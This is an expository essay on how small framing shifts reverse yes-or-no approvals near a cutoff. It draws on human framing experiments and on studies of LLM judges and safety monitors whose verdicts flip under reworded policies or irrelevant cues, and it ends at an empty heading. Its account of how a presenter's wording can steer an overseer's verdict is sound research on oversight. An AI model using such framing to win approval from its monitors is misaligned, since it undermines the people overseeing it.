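# How yes-or-no approval turns small framing shifts into reversed decisions

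## How a leaning becomes a yes or a no

Many decisions end in approval or rejection. A manager approves a purchase or sends it back, and a person or program supervising an AI system allows or blocks the system's next action. The judgement behind the answer is usually a matter of degree, and a change of wording can shift it slightly while the facts stay the same. Whether the shift changes the answer depends mostly on how close the judgement already was to the threshold between no and yes.

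Suppose a company wants an AI system to pay its suppliers' invoices without a human check, and the finance director must approve or reject the plan. One version of the proposal reports that the system handled 970 of 1,000 trial invoices correctly. Another, otherwise identical, reports that it mishandled 30. The two figures are equivalent, but the director approves the plan after reading the first version and would have rejected it after reading the second.

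The director is the *overseer*, the person, group or system that must approve or reject a proposal. The *presenter* is whoever chooses how to describe it. The overseer's *leaning* is the graded inclination towards approval before it becomes a yes or a no, and the *cutoff* is the level of leaning above which the answer is yes. Suppose the cutoff is 0 and the director's leaning is −0.03 when the proposal mentions 30 mishandled invoices. The *margin*, the distance between the leaning and the cutoff, is then 0.03. Mentioning the 970 correct invoices instead raises the leaning by 0.05, to +0.02, so the director approves. That rise is a *framing shift*, a change in leaning caused by describing the same facts differently. The approval is a *reversal*, a verdict that differs from the one the same overseer would have given under another description. The plan was a *close case* because the margin was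 smaller than the framing shift available to the presenter. If the leaning had been −0.6, the better wording would have raised it only to −0.55, and the director would have rejected both versions.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) created a similar situation with five large language models as the overseers. The models had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that an assistant had supposedly made for a user with several requirements. Within each task, the recommendation and customer reviews stayed fixed, while the accompanying account of the assistant's work varied from nothing at all to a long list of checks. A template produced these accounts, so a longer one reflected no extra work. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the models rejected 39% of the correct recommendations that came without an account and 60% of those that came with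 a detailed one. A presenter who added the detailed account to win approval would have made a correct recommendation more likely to be rejected. These are rates over many judgements, so they do not identify which rejections were reversals.

### The rule without noise

Write x for the leaning under some plain description, s for the framing shift that another description brings, and c for the cutoff. The overseer approves if

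x + s > c.

Suppose a favourable description shifts the leaning by a positive amount s. The verdict changes only if the original leaning was between c − s and c, because proposals already above the cutoff still pass and those more than s below it still fail. A reversal therefore requires a margin smaller than the shift. A favourable description also cannot turn a yes into a no, so a presenter who wants a rejection needs an unfavourable wording, which works on proposals just above the cutoff. If the presenter can search through many wordings for the best one, the shift grows, and more proposals are close enough to the cutoff to be reversed.

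Under this rule, the size of a shift has little to do with the size of its effect. A shift of 0.05 turns a rejection into an approval when the margin is 0.03, but leaves the decision unchanged when the margin is 0.06.

### Adding noise

Real overseers waver. The same person may approve a proposal on Monday and reject it on Thursday, and many language models give varying answers to an identical request. The usual way to represent this is to add a random term to the leaning, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the noise then serves as the unit in which leanings, shifts and cutoffs are all expressible. The chance of approval becomes

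P(approve) = Φ(x + s − c),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. At z = 0 it is one half. A framing shift of 0.2, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, has the following effect:

| Chance of approval before the shift | Leaning minus cutoff | Chance after a shift of 0.2 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 57.9% | 7.9 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 76.6% | 6.6 |
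| 90% | 1.28 | 93.1% | 3.1 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 99.4% | 0.4 |

The gain shrinks because Φ is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Its slope at the centre is about 0.4, and 0.4 times 0.2 gives the 8 points in the top row. With noise, a favourable shift changes the outcome for a proposal just under the cutoff about 8 times in 100, instead of every time, but a shift can now very occasionally change the outcome for a proposal with a comfortable margin.

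Some overseers show how strongly they lean toward a decision, so researchers can check whether reversals cluster near the cutoff. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight models that compare two answers to a question and give each a probability. The answer above the 0.5 cutoff wins. The researchers then added cues that should not matter, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. Excluding two of the tests, the cues flipped 30% of verdicts where the winning answer's original probability was below 0.6, and 3% of those where it was above 0.9.

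The two tests set apart also flipped confident verdicts. In one, an answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, and in the other, a fake citation was added to the better answer. A large margin protects a verdict only against smaller shifts, and these shifts were evidently large. They also may not have been pure framing shifts. Lukassen and colleagues concede that the emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear, and that distrusting an implausible citation may be sound judgement.

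An overseer who always gives the same answer may still have a narrow margin if the noise is small. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had LLMs label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe under a written policy. In one record, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge labelled this record unsafe under the original policy and in all three reruns, but safe when the policy's exception clause was moved to the front with its content unchanged. Moving the clause may have caused a large shift, or the judge may have had a tiny margin and even less noise, in which case we would expect four identical answers in a row. We can't tell which explanation is right from the yes-or-no verdicts alone.

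### How many verdicts reverse

For a whole stream of proposals, what counts is how many of them lie near the cutoff. Let f(x) be the density of leanings, so that the area under f between two points is the share of proposals between them. Without noise, a favourable shift s reverses the proposals between c − s and c:

share reversed = area under f from c − s to c ≈ f(c) × s.

The approximation treats that area as a thin rectangle with width s and height f(c), which is reasonable when the density hardly changes across the shift. With noise, the same formula gives the rise in the approval rate, provided f is the density of leanings with noise included.

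Suppose 1,000 proposals have leanings spread evenly between −1 and +1, the cutoff is 0, and there is no noise. There are then 500 proposals for each unit of leaning. A favourable shift of 0.05 changes the verdict from no to yes for proposals between −0.05 and 0, which is 500 × 0.05 = 25 of them. The other 975 verdicts, 500 approvals and 475 rejections, stay the same.

If the overseer had given graded ratings, all 1,000 of them would have moved. On a scale from 0 to 1, where the old −1 becomes 0 and the old +1 becomes 1, each rating rises by 0.025 and the average goes from 0.500 to 0.525. (If ratings cannot exceed 1, the few at the very top cannot rise the full 0.025, and the average gains 0.0247.) With yes-or-no answers, the approval rate also goes from 0.500 to 0.525, or from 500 proposals in 1,000 to 525. The presenter's total influence is the same in both formats, but ratings spread it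 over all the proposals, whereas yes-or-no answers concentrate it in the 25 that change from rejection to approval.

The exact match depends on the even spread. If the proposals crowd around the cutoff at twice that density, 50 verdicts reverse and the approval rate moves twice as far as the average rating. If most proposals are plainly good or plainly bad, the approval rate barely moves. A version of the result still holds for any spread. When ratings run from 0 to 1, their average equals the approval rate (the share of ratings above the cutoff) averaged over every cutoff between 0 and 1. A shift in the average rating therefore equals the average shift in the approval rate over those cutoffs. The extra influence a presenter gains at cutoffs where ratings are crowded is offset by reduced influence at cutoffs where ratings are sparse.

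Crowding also affects what experiments find, since researchers often select difficult cases. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of LLM judges under rewording and pressure, used borderline items for its main results. On an unfiltered sample of 100 items, five of its measures of verdict change were 5.3 to 12.7 percentage points lower.

Models that report probabilities let us measure the movement that a yes-or-no answer hides. For four of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tried, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict on 19 to 24% of the prompts. The verdict flipped about as often. Rating scales with several steps fall between yes-or-no answers and probabilities. A five-point scale has four cutoffs, so more cases lie near one, but crossing it changes the rating by only one step. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that compares the verdicts of 25 LLM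 judges on reworded requests, found that rewording lowered agreement by 0.181 on the task with ordered ratings and by 0.057 on the next most affected task. This is consistent with more cases lying near a cutoff, but the support is weak because the tasks may well differ in other ways.

### Moving the cutoff instead of the leaning

The condition x + s > c is the same as x > c − s, so raising every leaning by 0.05 gives the same verdicts as lowering the cutoff by 0.05. In the example with 1,000 proposals, either change turns the same 25 rejections into approvals.

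In practice, the cutoff reflects who bears the burden of proof. An overseer who approves unless someone demonstrates a serious risk has a lower cutoff than one who rejects unless someone demonstrates safety, so the two may have the same opinion of a proposal and return opposite verdicts. A presenter who can change the question from "Is there enough reason to go ahead?" to "Is there enough reason to stop?" may gain as much as one who finds a better description of the proposal, and someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell which happened.

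Weng and colleagues deliberately moved the cutoff by giving five LLM judges a strict safety policy and then a lenient one that covered the same risks, with wording such as "clear and significant violations" in place of "any violation". Each judge labelled 200 records under both policies. Between 32% and 71% of the labels changed, depending on the judge, and 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, as a lower cutoff for "safe" should produce. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary caseloads, because half the records in the pool were ambiguous, compared with only about 10% of the benchmark. A lenient policy is also a different rule, so a judge should respond to it. It is more troubling that moving an exception clause, with no change to the rule, altered up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate at which the judges already contradicted their own verdicts.

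### One wavering overseer or many steady ones

An approval rate of 50% can describe one overseer who wavers, or a hundred people of whom fifty always approve and fifty never do. The psychologist Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* distinguishes these situations. He studied comparisons, such as which of two handwriting specimens is better. He observed that one person gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and he used the proportion of each answer to measure how far apart the two specimens are. His first case is one observer who judges each pair many times, and his second is a group in which everyone judges each pair once. The normal distribution is part of how Thurstone defines the scale for the single observer, but for the group it is an assumption, which he thought safe "if the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices".

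That proviso matters a good deal for framing. Let people's average leaning be m, let their leanings vary normally around it with standard deviation τ, and let each person also have noise of standard deviation 1. The approval rate in the group is then

Φ((m + s − c) / √(1 + τ²)).

With no spread between people, a shift of 0.2 raises a 50% approval rate to 57.9%, as before. With a spread of τ = 1, the same shift raises it to 55.6%. If instead half the group has a leaning 2 below the cutoff and the other half 2 above, the approval rate is still 50%, but the shift raises it only to 51.1%. So we can't tell from the approval rate alone how much a presenter could change it.

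A single reversal usually cannot be observed directly. It is a difference between the verdict an overseer gave and the verdict the same overseer would have given under another description, and only the first verdict exists. An overseer who has read one description cannot judge the other as if for the first time, and asking again later adds new noise as well as the effects of memory. Experimenters therefore randomly assign people to one description or the other and compare approval rates. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so they can attribute a difference too large for chance to the description.

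The comparison shows only the net change. A difference of 8 percentage points could mean that 8% of people would switch from no to yes and none the other way, or that 20% would switch to yes and 12% to no.

If the overseer is noisy, comparing approval rates measures the effect of framing better than counting changed verdicts. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals with leanings between −1 and +1, adding noise of standard deviation 1 makes about 410 verdicts differ between two rounds with identical descriptions. A shift of 0.05 in the second round adds only about 17 approvals on average, compared with 25 without noise, because the noise moves many cases beyond the original range and leaves fewer near the cutoff. Someone who blamed the framing for every changed verdict would overstate its effect more than twentyfold.

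Studies of language models can deal with this directly, because a model has no memory of an earlier request unless someone supplies it. Researchers send the identical request several times, measure how often the verdict changes, and subtract that rate. For GPT-5.4-mini, one of the judges that Weng and colleagues tested, rewording the policy without changing its meaning altered 7 to 9% of verdicts, which would have made it look like the least stable of their four main judges. But 6.8% of its verdicts also changed between identical runs, and the excess of 1.1% was not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.7% of its verdicts between identical runs and had an excess of 3.6%. *JudgeSense* also scores each judge against its own consistency on identical requests. Six of the eight models that Lukassen and colleagues examined repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on one of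 the two sets of questions. With so little noise, seeing a verdict change on an altered request is about as close as one can get to observing a reversal.

Repetition also lets researchers compare majority verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two LLM judges answered ten questions 20 times under each of two equivalent instructions. The majority verdict differed between the instructions in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Inconsistency rose most on questions that were already borderline, as the model would predict. Twenty repetitions are also least conclusive on those questions, because a judge equally likely to give either answer can produce opposite majorities by chance.

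### Signal detection theory

The idea that noise turns a graded impression into varying answers predates Thurstone. *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited* traces it to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 attributed people's inconsistent judgements of similar stimuli to the sum of many small independent errors. Such sums tend towards a normal distribution, which is the usual justification for the bell curve in the formula above.

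Radar researchers developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s (Anderson, 2015, *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*), and psychologists soon adapted it to human decisions. In the primer in *Beyond detection rate*, the basic rule is to answer yes if the evidence on a trial exceeds a criterion, which is another name for the cutoff. The theory adds a second distribution because some trials contain a signal and others only noise. We can then separately assess how well an overseer distinguishes signal from noise and how readily the overseer answers yes.

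Let H be the share of yes answers when yes is correct, F the share of yes answers when it is wrong, and Z the inverse of Φ, which converts a proportion back into a distance in standard deviations. Sensitivity is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), and the criterion is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], measured from the midpoint between the two distributions. If a framing shift raises every leaning by s, Z(H) and Z(F) both rise by s, so d′ stays the same and c falls by s. A change in all the leanings therefore appears as a change in the criterion, because x + s > c and x > c − s are the same condition.

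Chen and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They treated "reject" as the yes answer. Between no account and a detailed one, the criterion moved from −0.94 to −1.59, towards rejection, and d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66. Approval of correct recommendations fell from 61% to 40%, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.53 against approval. The same shift should lower approval of flawed recommendations from 1.4% to about 0.3%, and the observed figure was 0%. The change of presentation therefore lowered approval by 21 percentage points for correct recommendations and by about 1 for flawed ones, because the flawed ones were already far below the cutoff. These figures pool five models, three of which account for most of the movement. Because the models rejected nearly all flawed recommendations, d′ is hard to measure precisely.

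In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) randomly assigned 290 people to five groups. Everyone saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. One group worked alone, another explored the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation, and the other three received an AI recommendation in some form. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The criterion, which measures how much evidence a person needs to say yes, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower with a recommendation than without any AI help. The tool that made no recommendation did not change it significantly. But the recommendations were right 70% of the time, so a reader who gives them some weight is responding to information. Isolating a framing shift requires giving both groups the same facts and changing only how they are presented.

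## Two wording experiments on human choices

Psychologists have measured framing shifts in people for more than forty years, and two of their experiments bear closely on approval decisions. In the disease problem, researchers changed how they described the options. In the custody problem, they kept the description the same but asked some people which option they would choose and others which they would reject. The disease problem still produces a framing effect, though usually a much smaller one than in the original experiment. Attempts to repeat the custody result have had mixed success.

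### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at two North American universities to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes. A group of 152 read this description of the programme with a guaranteed outcome: "If Program A is adopted, 200 people will be saved." Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

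A separate group of 155 read options described in terms of deaths. Their certain programme was worded "If Program C is adopted 400 people will die." Program D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people would. Programs A and C have the same outcome, and B and D are the same gamble. Yet 72% of the first group chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of the second.

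We count the certain programme as the yes answer and use the normal model to convert these percentages into leanings. A rate of 72% puts the average leaning 0.583 standard deviations above the cutoff, and 22% puts it 0.772 below, so the framing shift is about 1.36 standard deviations. Because each student answered once, the standard deviation here includes differences between people as well as variation within each person.

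If the two groups were alike, at most 22% of people would have chosen the certain programme under both wordings. Between 50% and 72% would therefore have chosen it when they read about lives saved but taken the gamble when they read about deaths.

The problem is a close case by design. Every programme leaves 200 people alive on average, so only people's attitude to risk separates the options. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved or lost counts for less than the one before. For illustration, suppose that saving n lives has a value of √n and losing n lives has a value of −√n. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2, so people would choose the certain programme. When the outcomes are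 described as deaths, the certain programme has a value of −√400 = −20 and the gamble has a value of −⅔ × √600 ≈ −16.3, so people would choose the gamble.

By the same arithmetic, the wording does not reverse the choice when the options are far enough apart. If the certain programme saved 400 people, its 200 deaths would count as a loss of 14.1, smaller than the gamble's 16.3, so it would be the better option under both wordings. With these square roots, the wording reverses the choice only if the certain programme saves between 67 and 333 people. The full theory uses different curves and replaces probabilities with decision weights, so the exact limits mean little, but curves of this general shape still leave some choices that a change of wording cannot reverse.

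Tversky and Kahneman report an unpublished study that is closer to approving a single proposal. People considered a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. They found it less attractive when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as fully protecting against one of two equally likely virus strains, although the reduction in risk was the same.

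Professional experience does not remove the effect. Tversky and Kahneman saw the disease reversal among university faculty and physicians, and later experimenters found framing effects among financial advisers and hospital leaders, using problems adapted to those professions. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) found that an AI decision model called Jev barely changed its answers, choosing the certain programme in 100% of responses about lives saved and 97% of those about deaths.

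### How large framing effects usually are

Researchers usually report the size of a framing effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. For choices between two options, they estimate d from percentages, and different methods give slightly different values. The estimate is still close enough to the shift in the approval formula for rough calculations.

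The average effects are far below 1.36. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, describes the effect as reliable across hundreds of papers, but his 1998 meta-analysis of 230 estimates from 136 studies put the average d at about 0.31. Experiments from 1997 to 2003 on choices between a safer and a riskier option averaged 0.44, and the versions of the disease problem among them averaged 0.43. Experiments from the same period in which people rated a single item under a positive or a negative label, such as "75% lean" or "25% fat" for ground beef, are a closer match to judging one proposal, and they averaged only 0.26.

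McDonald et al. (2021) conducted a meta-analysis of 146 experiments on moral judgements, with 49,564 participants. The average framing effect was 0.50 in experiments that gave each wording to different people. They also found evidence of publication bias, which inflates such averages because journals print positive results more readily than null ones.

The table applies these shifts to two proposals, one with a 50% chance of approval and one with a 90% chance. For the 90% proposal, it also shows an unfavourable shift of the same size.

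| Shift | Where the figure comes from | From 50%, favourable | From 90%, favourable | From 90%, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | Ratings of a single item, 1997–2003 | 60% | 94% | 85% |
| 0.31 | Meta-analysis of 1998 | 62% | 94% | 83% |
| 0.44 | Choices involving risk, 1997–2003 | 67% | 96% | 80% |
| 0.50 | Moral judgements | 69% | 96% | 78% |
| 1.36 | Original disease problem | 91% | over 99% | 47% |

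A shift of 0.31 adds 12 percentage points to an approval rate of 50% and 4 to a rate of 90%. An unfavourable description of the same strength lowers the 90% rate by about 7 points. An unfavourable shift as large as the original 1981 one would lower it to less than half, so anyone who took the 1981 result as typical would greatly overestimate how much a presenter can reduce support for a popular proposal.

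The estimates for risky choices from 1997 to 2003 also varied widely, from −0.77 to 1.52, and almost a quarter had the opposite sign to the one prospect theory predicts. The average was 0.50 in experiments that showed each person one wording and 0.18 in those that showed each person both, perhaps because some participants noticed that the wordings were equivalent and kept their answers consistent. An overseer who receives one description is in the same position as the people who saw one wording.

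Much of what researchers call framing would not count as a framing shift here. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% studied emphasis framing and about 20% compared equivalent descriptions. Emphasis framing draws attention to different considerations, such as by presenting government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as public spending. General figures for "framing" can therefore mislead. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) quotes a range of 0.3 to 0.8 for people, on a measure where the original disease result is about 1.05. Part of that range comes from jurors who were influenced by inadmissible evidence that a judge had told them to ignore, which is additional information rather than a different description of the same facts.

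The order in which people think of reasons seems to account for part of the effect. According to query theory, people consider the reasons for one option and then those for the other, and the wording influences which come first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that experimenters who changed this order reduced the effect of wording on choice from d = 0.92 to 0.39. If the two wordings put approval equally far above and below 50%, the gap between them shrinks from 35 percentage points to 15. The initial effect of 0.92 is about twice the usual average, so these experiments probably used problems that were unusually sensitive to wording.

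### Do the two wordings mean the same thing?

The psychologist David Mandel objected in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". Saving at least 200 people is better than a gamble that saves 200 on average. Likewise, a programme under which at least 400 people die is worse than a gamble with an average of 400 deaths. Someone who read the sentences this way could choose the certain programme under one wording and the gamble under the other without being inconsistent.

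The 200 in the original description of Program A can be read as "at least 200" because the description is incomplete. It mentions the 200 people who live but leaves out the other 400, while the description of Program B gives both possible outcomes. A complete description of Program A would add that 400 people die. Because the two numbers add up to all 600 people, the 200 could then only mean exactly 200.

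In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested Mandel's objection by varying which outcomes the descriptions mentioned, with nine combinations for gains and nine for losses. They concluded that mismatched descriptions cause part of the framing effect. DeKay repeated the experiment in 2026 with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between completely described options. The framing effect persisted when the descriptions were complete and matched, so Mandel's objection explains only part of the original result.

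Kühberger argues that framing effects reflect generally adaptive ways of thinking, and that calling them irrational is a mistake. In ordinary conversation, a speaker's choice of words often carries information, so a listener who responds to it may well be reasoning sensibly.

This defence does more to show that the overseer is reasonable than that the decision is sound. Suppose a presenter knows that a programme will save exactly 200 people and writes "200 people will be saved", expecting the overseer to read it as "at least 200". The overseer can reasonably read it that way, but the approval still depends on which of two true descriptions of the same programme the presenter chose.

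### The custody problem

In *Choosing versus rejecting*, Shafir (1993) kept the descriptions the same and changed the question. The 170 participants imagined serving on a jury in a custody case over one child. Parent A had an average income, average health, average working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also an extremely active social life, a lot of work-related travel and minor health problems. One group chose which parent should get sole custody, and the other chose which parent should be denied it.

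One parent must get the child, so denying custody to Parent A is the same as awarding it to Parent B, and the two questions should give matching answers. Shafir predicted that they would not, because people who are choosing look for reasons in favour of an option and people who are rejecting look for reasons against. He called this principle *compatibility*. Parent B offers stronger reasons of both kinds, so people should both choose and reject Parent B more often than they would if their answers to the two questions were consistent.

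A majority chose to award custody to Parent B under one question (64%) and to deny it under the other (55%). The 45% of the deny group who did not choose Parent B in effect preferred that parent, so the change of question lowered the preference from 64% to 45%, a shift of 0.48 on the normal model.

Shafir found the same pattern in seven other problems, including ones about holidays, lotteries and ice cream. Later attempts to replicate it failed. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments in several countries, gave the custody problem to thousands of people and found a small effect in the opposite direction.

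In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) then repeated all eight problems in a preregistered study with 1,026 online participants. Two problems gave results like Shafir's, two gave the opposite, and four showed no clear effect. The average effect was d = −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.03. In the custody problem, 54.3% awarded custody to Parent B and 47.5% denied it, so the preference for Parent B differed by only 1.8 points between the two wordings, compared with 19 points in the original study.

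The table shows the percentage of people who preferred the mixed option, which has stronger advantages and stronger drawbacks, in each of the seven problems with two options. People asked to reject an option count as preferring the mixed option if they rejected the other one.

| Problem | 1993, choosing | 1993, rejecting | 2021, choosing | 2021, rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 64% | 45% | 54% | 53% |
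| Holiday | 67% | 52% | 44% | 49% |
| Course | 75% | 65% | 55% | 59% |
| Lottery, first pair | 75% | 50% | 82% | 69% |
| Lottery, second pair | 77% | 60% | 85% | 67% |
| Ice cream | 72% | 55% | 56% | 53% |
| Political candidate | 21% | 8% | 9% | 29% |

Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, blamed the age of the materials. They asked people to rate the parents' attributes from −5 to 5, and Parent A's supposedly neutral attributes scored between 1.24 and 2.62. A parent with average working hours may look more appealing now than in 1993. But the ratings from the original pilot no longer exist, so nobody can measure how much opinions have changed.

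Shafir and Cheek used the new ratings to write two updated versions of the problem. In one, with 552 participants, 71% chose the mixed parent when asked whom to award custody, and 57% did when asked whom to deny it. In the other, with 564 participants, the figures were 67% and 52%. The shifts were 0.73 and 0.49, at least as large as in the original problem. The results are good evidence that the pattern can occur but weaker evidence that it is common, because both versions concern custody and the researchers selected the attributes to suit the hypothesis.

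### Rejecting may be noisier than choosing

In 1997 the psychologist Douglas Wedell proposed another explanation, which he called *accentuation* and which does not involve reasons for and against. He suggested that people give more weight to the differences between options when they choose than when they reject. The more attractive option should then get more support when people choose, whether or not it is the mixed one. Chandrashekar and colleagues found evidence for this in their data. Rejecting lowered support for the mixed option in the lottery problems, where most people preferred it, and raised support for it in the candidate problem, where most people disliked it.

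Ganzach (2025), in *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility*, points out that extra noise would have the same result. Rejecting may be harder than choosing, so people would make more mistakes and their answers would move towards an even split. Suppose 80% of people choose an option, but mistakes raise the share who reject it from 20% to 30%. The shares choosing and rejecting it then add up to 110%, even though nobody gave extra weight to its advantages or drawbacks.

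The normal model can represent this if the standard deviation of the noise is twice as large for rejecting as for choosing. Given the choosing percentages in the 2021 replication, we would then expect the mixed option to get 67% and 70% in the two lottery problems and 25% in the candidate problem when people reject. The observed figures were 69%, 67% and 29%. We would also expect almost no effect in the four problems where opinion was nearly even, and Chandrashekar and colleagues found no significant effect in those problems.

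Simple misreading would explain the gaps in all three lopsided problems about as well, if 20% to 26% of the rejecting group had named the option they liked instead of the one they wanted to reject. Shafir and Cheek also think response errors play a significant role. Ganzach suspects that the online participants in the replication put less effort into the task than Shafir's students did, which would make such errors more likely.

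Extra noise cannot explain everything, though, because it moves preferences towards 50% but never past it. In the first of the updated custody problems, 71% preferred the mixed parent when choosing and only 43% did when rejecting. With 280 people in the rejecting group, chance would produce a result that far from 50% only about one time in fifty. The 1993 candidate problem is also hard to explain by noise, because 79% opposed the mixed candidate when choosing and 92% did when rejecting, which is further from an even split.

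Ganzach concludes that accentuation fits the published studies better than compatibility, and he seems to be right about the replications. The two exceptions suggest that compatibility does occur, but only under favourable conditions. He proposes testing compatibility on mixed options that are less attractive than the alternatives, because the two explanations predict opposite results there.

### Whether firm preferences protect people

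The rule from the previous section implies that a framing shift should move people with firm preferences less often than people who are nearly undecided. The original disease problem cannot test this because Tversky and Kahneman recorded only which programme people chose, not how strongly they preferred it.

Chandrashekar and colleagues asked people to rate both options from 0 to 5 after answering. A large difference between someone's ratings indicates a firm preference. These differences predicted answers better among people asked which option to choose than among people asked which to reject. The gap between choosing and rejecting was therefore larger for people with firm preferences than for those who rated the options about equally.

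We would expect this result if rejecting adds noise instead of shifting the leaning, even though it looks like the reverse of what the rule implies. When noise doubles, a preference of 50% stays at 50%, one of 91% falls to about 75%, and the effect shrinks again only when support is nearly unanimous. So noise can add mistakes even when a decision is fairly clear.

The ratings also suggest that changing the question hardly affected people's leanings. The average rating of the mixed option differed between the groups by at most 0.09 standard deviations, though their answers differed by up to 20 percentage points. People gave the ratings after their decisions and on a separate page, so a temporary shift could have worn off by then. Still, the pattern fits mistakes in answering better than a lasting change of opinion.

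People can also reject a better option when the description hides its advantage. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two pairs of gambles and asked them to pick one from each pair. 73% chose the combination that gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the combination with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When another 86 people saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. An overseer's decision likewise depends on the advantage they perceive, and splitting the decision into parts can hide a real one.

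### Asking "approve?" or "reject?"

The custody experiments do not show how a question's wording affects approvals in general. An organisation that asks its overseers "Should we reject this?" cannot assume that this wording will make them more cautious.

If compatibility is at work, the wording of the question should matter most for proposals with large benefits and serious drawbacks, such as a new AI system that would save a company a lot of money but might leak customer data. Asking whether to reject the system would direct attention to the risk of a leak and lower the chance of approval. The wording should make little difference for a routine software update with no major benefits or drawbacks.

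If asking about rejection mainly adds noise, it could let more bad proposals through. Suppose only 5% of overseers would approve a dangerous plan when asked whether to approve it. If one in four misread "reject" and gave the opposite of their intended answer, approval would rise to 27.5%. Professional overseers would presumably make fewer mistakes than volunteers in an online survey, but even a 5% error rate would nearly double approval, to 9.5%.

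Real approvals also differ from the custody problem because they usually have a default. Asking an overseer for reasons to reject can also shift the burden of proof, which lowers the cutoff for approval. We can't estimate the size of that effect from the custody experiments, because the jury had to pick one of two parents under either question.

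## An AI decision model whose leaning can be read

Researchers have to infer people's leanings from their choices or later ratings, but some AI systems report a leaning with every decision. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, takes a description of a situation and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of written text. In a preprint from October 2026, Imperatrice and colleagues analysed 41,500 of its responses. About 16,500 were to problems that psychologists use to demonstrate faulty reasoning in people, and the rest were price recommendations for car buyers of different ethnicity and gender. The researchers presented most of the psychological problems in two versions, the original and an adapted one, in case Jev did well only on famous examples. They also listed the possible answers in both orders.

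Jev chooses the answer with the highest probability, so with two answers the cutoff is 0.5. It also returns a confidence score, which for two answers is twice the margin between the chosen answer's probability and the cutoff. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.95 has a margin of 0.45 and a confidence of 0.90. Jev is designed to reach a verdict by comparing a leaning with a cutoff, while the idea that people do so is an assumption.

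### Large shifts that left the choice unchanged

In the original disease problem, the wording about deaths changed only 15 of Jev's 500 choices, or 3%, but it raised the average probability of the gamble by 34 percentage points. Jev's confidence was about 90% when the problem mentioned lives saved, so the gamble started at about 5% and rose to about 39%. It needed to rise about 45 points to reach 50% and reverse the choice. If the gamble had started at 20%, the same shift would have reversed the choice.

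The few choices that changed also fit the rule. All 15 occurred when the gamble was listed first, which raised its probability to about 0.42, from about 0.375 when it was listed second. Jev's probabilities varied a little between identical requests, and the reported confidence intervals suggest a standard deviation of about 0.05 with the gamble first and 0.04 with it second. If this variation were normally distributed, 5% to 6% of responses would be expected to cross the cutoff with the gamble first and about 0.1% with it second. Imperatrice and colleagues observed 6% and 0%.

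In the adapted problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses, but the wording about losses lowered the probability of the gamble by 11 points on average. The wording moved the leaning in opposite directions in the two problems, but someone who saw only the choices would conclude that it had little or no effect in either. Jev was also closer to reversing its choice in the adapted problem than the unanimous responses suggest, because the margin under the wording about gains was only about 0.19. A shift towards the gamble as large as the one in the original problem would have reversed the choice.

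In the sunk-cost problem, people often continue a project because they have already spent money on it, although only future costs and benefits should matter. Jev had to say whether to invest in an unattractive project, with or without earlier spending, and again its responses were unanimous, with all 2,000 rejecting the investment. Earlier spending still raised the average probability of investing from 1% to 6.5% in the original problem and from 0% to 9% in the adapted one. Earlier spending is an additional fact, so this is not strictly a framing shift, but it moved Jev's leaning even though it should not affect the decision.

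### A smaller shift that changed a third of the choices

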